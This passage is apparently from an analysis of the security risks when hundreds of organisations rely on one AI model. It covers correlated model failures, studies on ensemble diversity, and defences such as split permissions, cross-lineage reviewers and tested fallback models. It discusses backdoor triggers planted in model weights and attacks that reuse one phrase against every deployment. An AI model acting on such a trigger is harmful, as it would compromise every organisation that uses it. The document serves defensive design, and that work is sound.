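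Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously, but argue that it is usually modest. Different algorithms also make correlated mistakes, they argue, which weakens the benefit of having many, and firms can look for new information when it gives them an advantage. They report that in a more general version of the hiring market, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach by choosing for themselves. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a tight bound of this kind and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

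A single system can also combine many judgements. Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates and compared a shared ranking, separate rankings, and a shared ranking that averaged the separate ones. The averaged ranking did best, followed closely by the separate rankings. They acknowledge that building an averaged ranking may be impractical, because somebody has to produce the separate judgements first.

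### Which arguments apply to privileged access

The reply about jobs does not apply to back doors, because it relies on one candidate's rejection leaving a job for somebody else. A back door at one company does not protect the others, and all 380 organisations in a block can suffer at once. Hedden and Raghavan recognise that their argument depends on this feature of hiring. They give film awards as a case without it, because every jury could honour the same actor.

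The limit on lost welfare does not help either, because it concerns the average quality of hires when firms compete for the same people, while the danger from a shared fault comes from rare, simultaneous failures. Kleinberg and Raghavan's new result also depends on that competition, so it applies only loosely here. When one shop's agent repairs a payment page, it does not leave a worse page for another shop's agent. The older objection about shocks, which they set aside to show something less obvious, does fit this case.

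Their account of incentives partly carries over. A company choosing the most capable model considers its own work and risk. It has little reason to consider that joining a block of 380 makes the block more attractive to attackers, who can reuse one trigger against every member. Many companies could each choose reasonably and together create a peak that none of them wanted.

The strongest argument for uniformity comes from Hedden and Raghavan, who suggest that problems may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using uniformity deliberately, by having independent copies of the same program share the monitoring for flaws and attacks and alert one another to any they detect. API customers already get some of this shared monitoring through the provider's records, while users of an open model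 would have to organise it themselves.

Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to uniformity may be that it can also stop people from learning about alternatives. They simulated people who always choose the option with the best results so far. When everyone shared the same results, they failed to identify the better option more often than when separate groups learned independently. If early experience made one model look safest and every company adopted it, nobody would collect evidence that another was safer. Even a few companies using other models would help provide that evidence.

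### What spreading the work achieves

Suppose each model has an independent 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. The 380 organisations could all use one model or divide evenly among four.

| | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one model has a fault | 10% | 34% |
| Organisations exposed by each faulty model | 380 | 95 |
| Average number exposed | 38 | 38 |
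| Chance that all 380 are exposed | 10% | 0.01% |

Spreading the work leaves the average unchanged but replaces a rare large incident with smaller, more frequent ones. This is worth doing if large incidents do disproportionate harm, as they would if 380 organisations needed the same few investigators at once or if several were hospitals in one city. It helps less when a fault causes the same small loss wherever it occurs.

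The table also assumes that the models fail independently. If half of each model's 10% risk came from a weakness common to all four, the chance of exposing everyone would be about 5%, half the chance with one model.

### Do different models fail separately?

Existing models' faults are far from independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents a specification for a missile-interception program that researchers had used to test human programmers in 1986. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed an initial test, and Ron and colleagues ran those programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

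Many of the programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using another company's agent did not guarantee that a program would avoid this mistake. When two programs from different agent systems both had failures, they failed on exactly the same inputs in 55% of cases, compared with 65% for two programs from the same system.

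Combining the programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures. The worst group failed 419 times, which is what happens when two members share the common mistake.

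Ghanem describes a similar result by Nogueira and colleagues. Combining models made their failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts. Ghanem warns that a vendor's name is weak evidence of independence and recommends remeasuring the correlation whenever a model changes.

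Tieman and Markou tested a way of choosing models that are more likely to fail separately. They collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together:

distance = (joint size − smaller size) / larger size

If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 together, the distance is 300/500, or 0.6. If they share a lot of structure and compress to 520 together, the distance is 0.24. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from the same answers with their bytes shuffled, since that part reflects only length and the mix of characters. The remaining distance modestly predicted which models would choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, and it was a better predictor than how much the answers differed in meaning.

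They used the measure to pick diverse groups of five models and compared them with other groups of similar ability. Under majority voting, the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other groups. Tieman and Markou think the gain is small partly because there was little diversity, even among models from 20 providers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that a common teacher makes models' weaknesses overlap, which suggests that continued distillation could reduce that diversity further.

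In the same experiment, when four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they did answer. For the shop's coding agent, a failure to agree would mean that a command never runs and the payment page stays broken. Both experiments measured ordinary mistakes. Models that make different errors in geometry may still respond alike to a planted phrase, and nobody has shown that voting would block that response.

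### More models can mean more ways in

The benefit of using several models also depends on how they are divided among companies. If four companies each give a different model access to their systems, a fault in one model endangers one company. But if a single company gives all four models administrator rights, a fault in any of them endangers that company. With the 10% risk per model used above, the company's chance of having at least one faulty agent rises to 34% with four models.

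Bruce Schneier co-wrote a 2003 paper warning about Microsoft's dominance, and still thought monocultures dangerous when he returned to the subject. But he argued that a mixed computer network can be less secure than a uniform one, because an attacker needs only one weak component. Running two systems also takes more expertise and money, and Schneier judged that one system set up by experts is far safer than two set up by administrators who know them less well. Two systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers.

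Fred Schneider's workshop report separates three kinds of attack, all with close parallels among agents. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a system is set up, such as giving an agent rights it does not need. The workshop participants thought the best defence against these was a single, carefully built configuration. They expected configuration attacks to be the most common kind, but had no data to confirm it. Technology attacks exploit flaws in the product itself, such as a trigger in a model's weights, and uniformity makes these worse. Trust attacks exploit one system's trust in another, and adding different systems can increase the risk that an attacker who compromises one machine can reach the rest. The report advised the Air Force to standardise its desktops and then add variety automatically, by randomising details inside each copy of the software.

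A company can follow similar advice by standardising the rules around its agents while varying the models. Every agent could run under the same narrow permissions, logging and network restrictions, whatever model it uses. The company could also divide access, so that one model writes code but cannot release it, and an unrelated model reviews the code but cannot change it. A planted phrase would then have to work on both models to put a back door into the live shop. If each model had full access and worked alone, the phrase would need to work on only one.

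Even a reviewer from another lineage helps only if it can refuse. Reid and colleagues warn that when several models share a weakness, their agreement can be mistaken for independent confirmation. The software that collects the models' decisions also needs protection, because an attacker who controls it can ignore every decision.

### Preparing a fallback model

A company can benefit from a second model without running it every day. It can keep the model in reserve and switch to it when the first becomes unsafe or unavailable. Before an incident, the company would need to test the reserve model with its own prompts and tools, check that it comes from a different lineage, and prepare an account for it. Keeping that account disabled until the switch avoids giving attackers another way into the company's systems.

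Without this preparation, a fast shut-off can interrupt a lot of work. If a provider withdrew its model on day 20 and each of the 380 organisations then needed 30 days to approve a replacement, together they would lose 11,400 organisation-days of work, more than the 9,120 organisation-days of exposure in the original example. Some organisations would probably keep using a faulty model to avoid the interruption, if they could. Fred Schneider's report found a similar weakness in automatic diversity, which often stops an attack by crashing the program and so does little for systems that must stay available.

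The tests also go out of date. Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update, because a new model version can change how the agents around it behave. A fallback behind an API alias would need retesting most, since it can change without notice. Practising the switch to the fallback every few months would reveal most of these problems while the main model still worked.

An open-weight fallback on the shop's own machines would still work if the main model were withdrawn or its provider taken over. If the main model is open-weight, an API-served fallback gives the shop a model to use while it waits for new weights. In both cases the shop should test the fallback with any known trigger before giving it access.

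Organisations also need to avoid all choosing the same reserve model. If the 380 customers switched to one popular model on the same afternoon, its provider might not have enough computers to serve them. If it did, the customers would again all be exposed to any fault in a single model, and few of them would have used its agents on live systems before.
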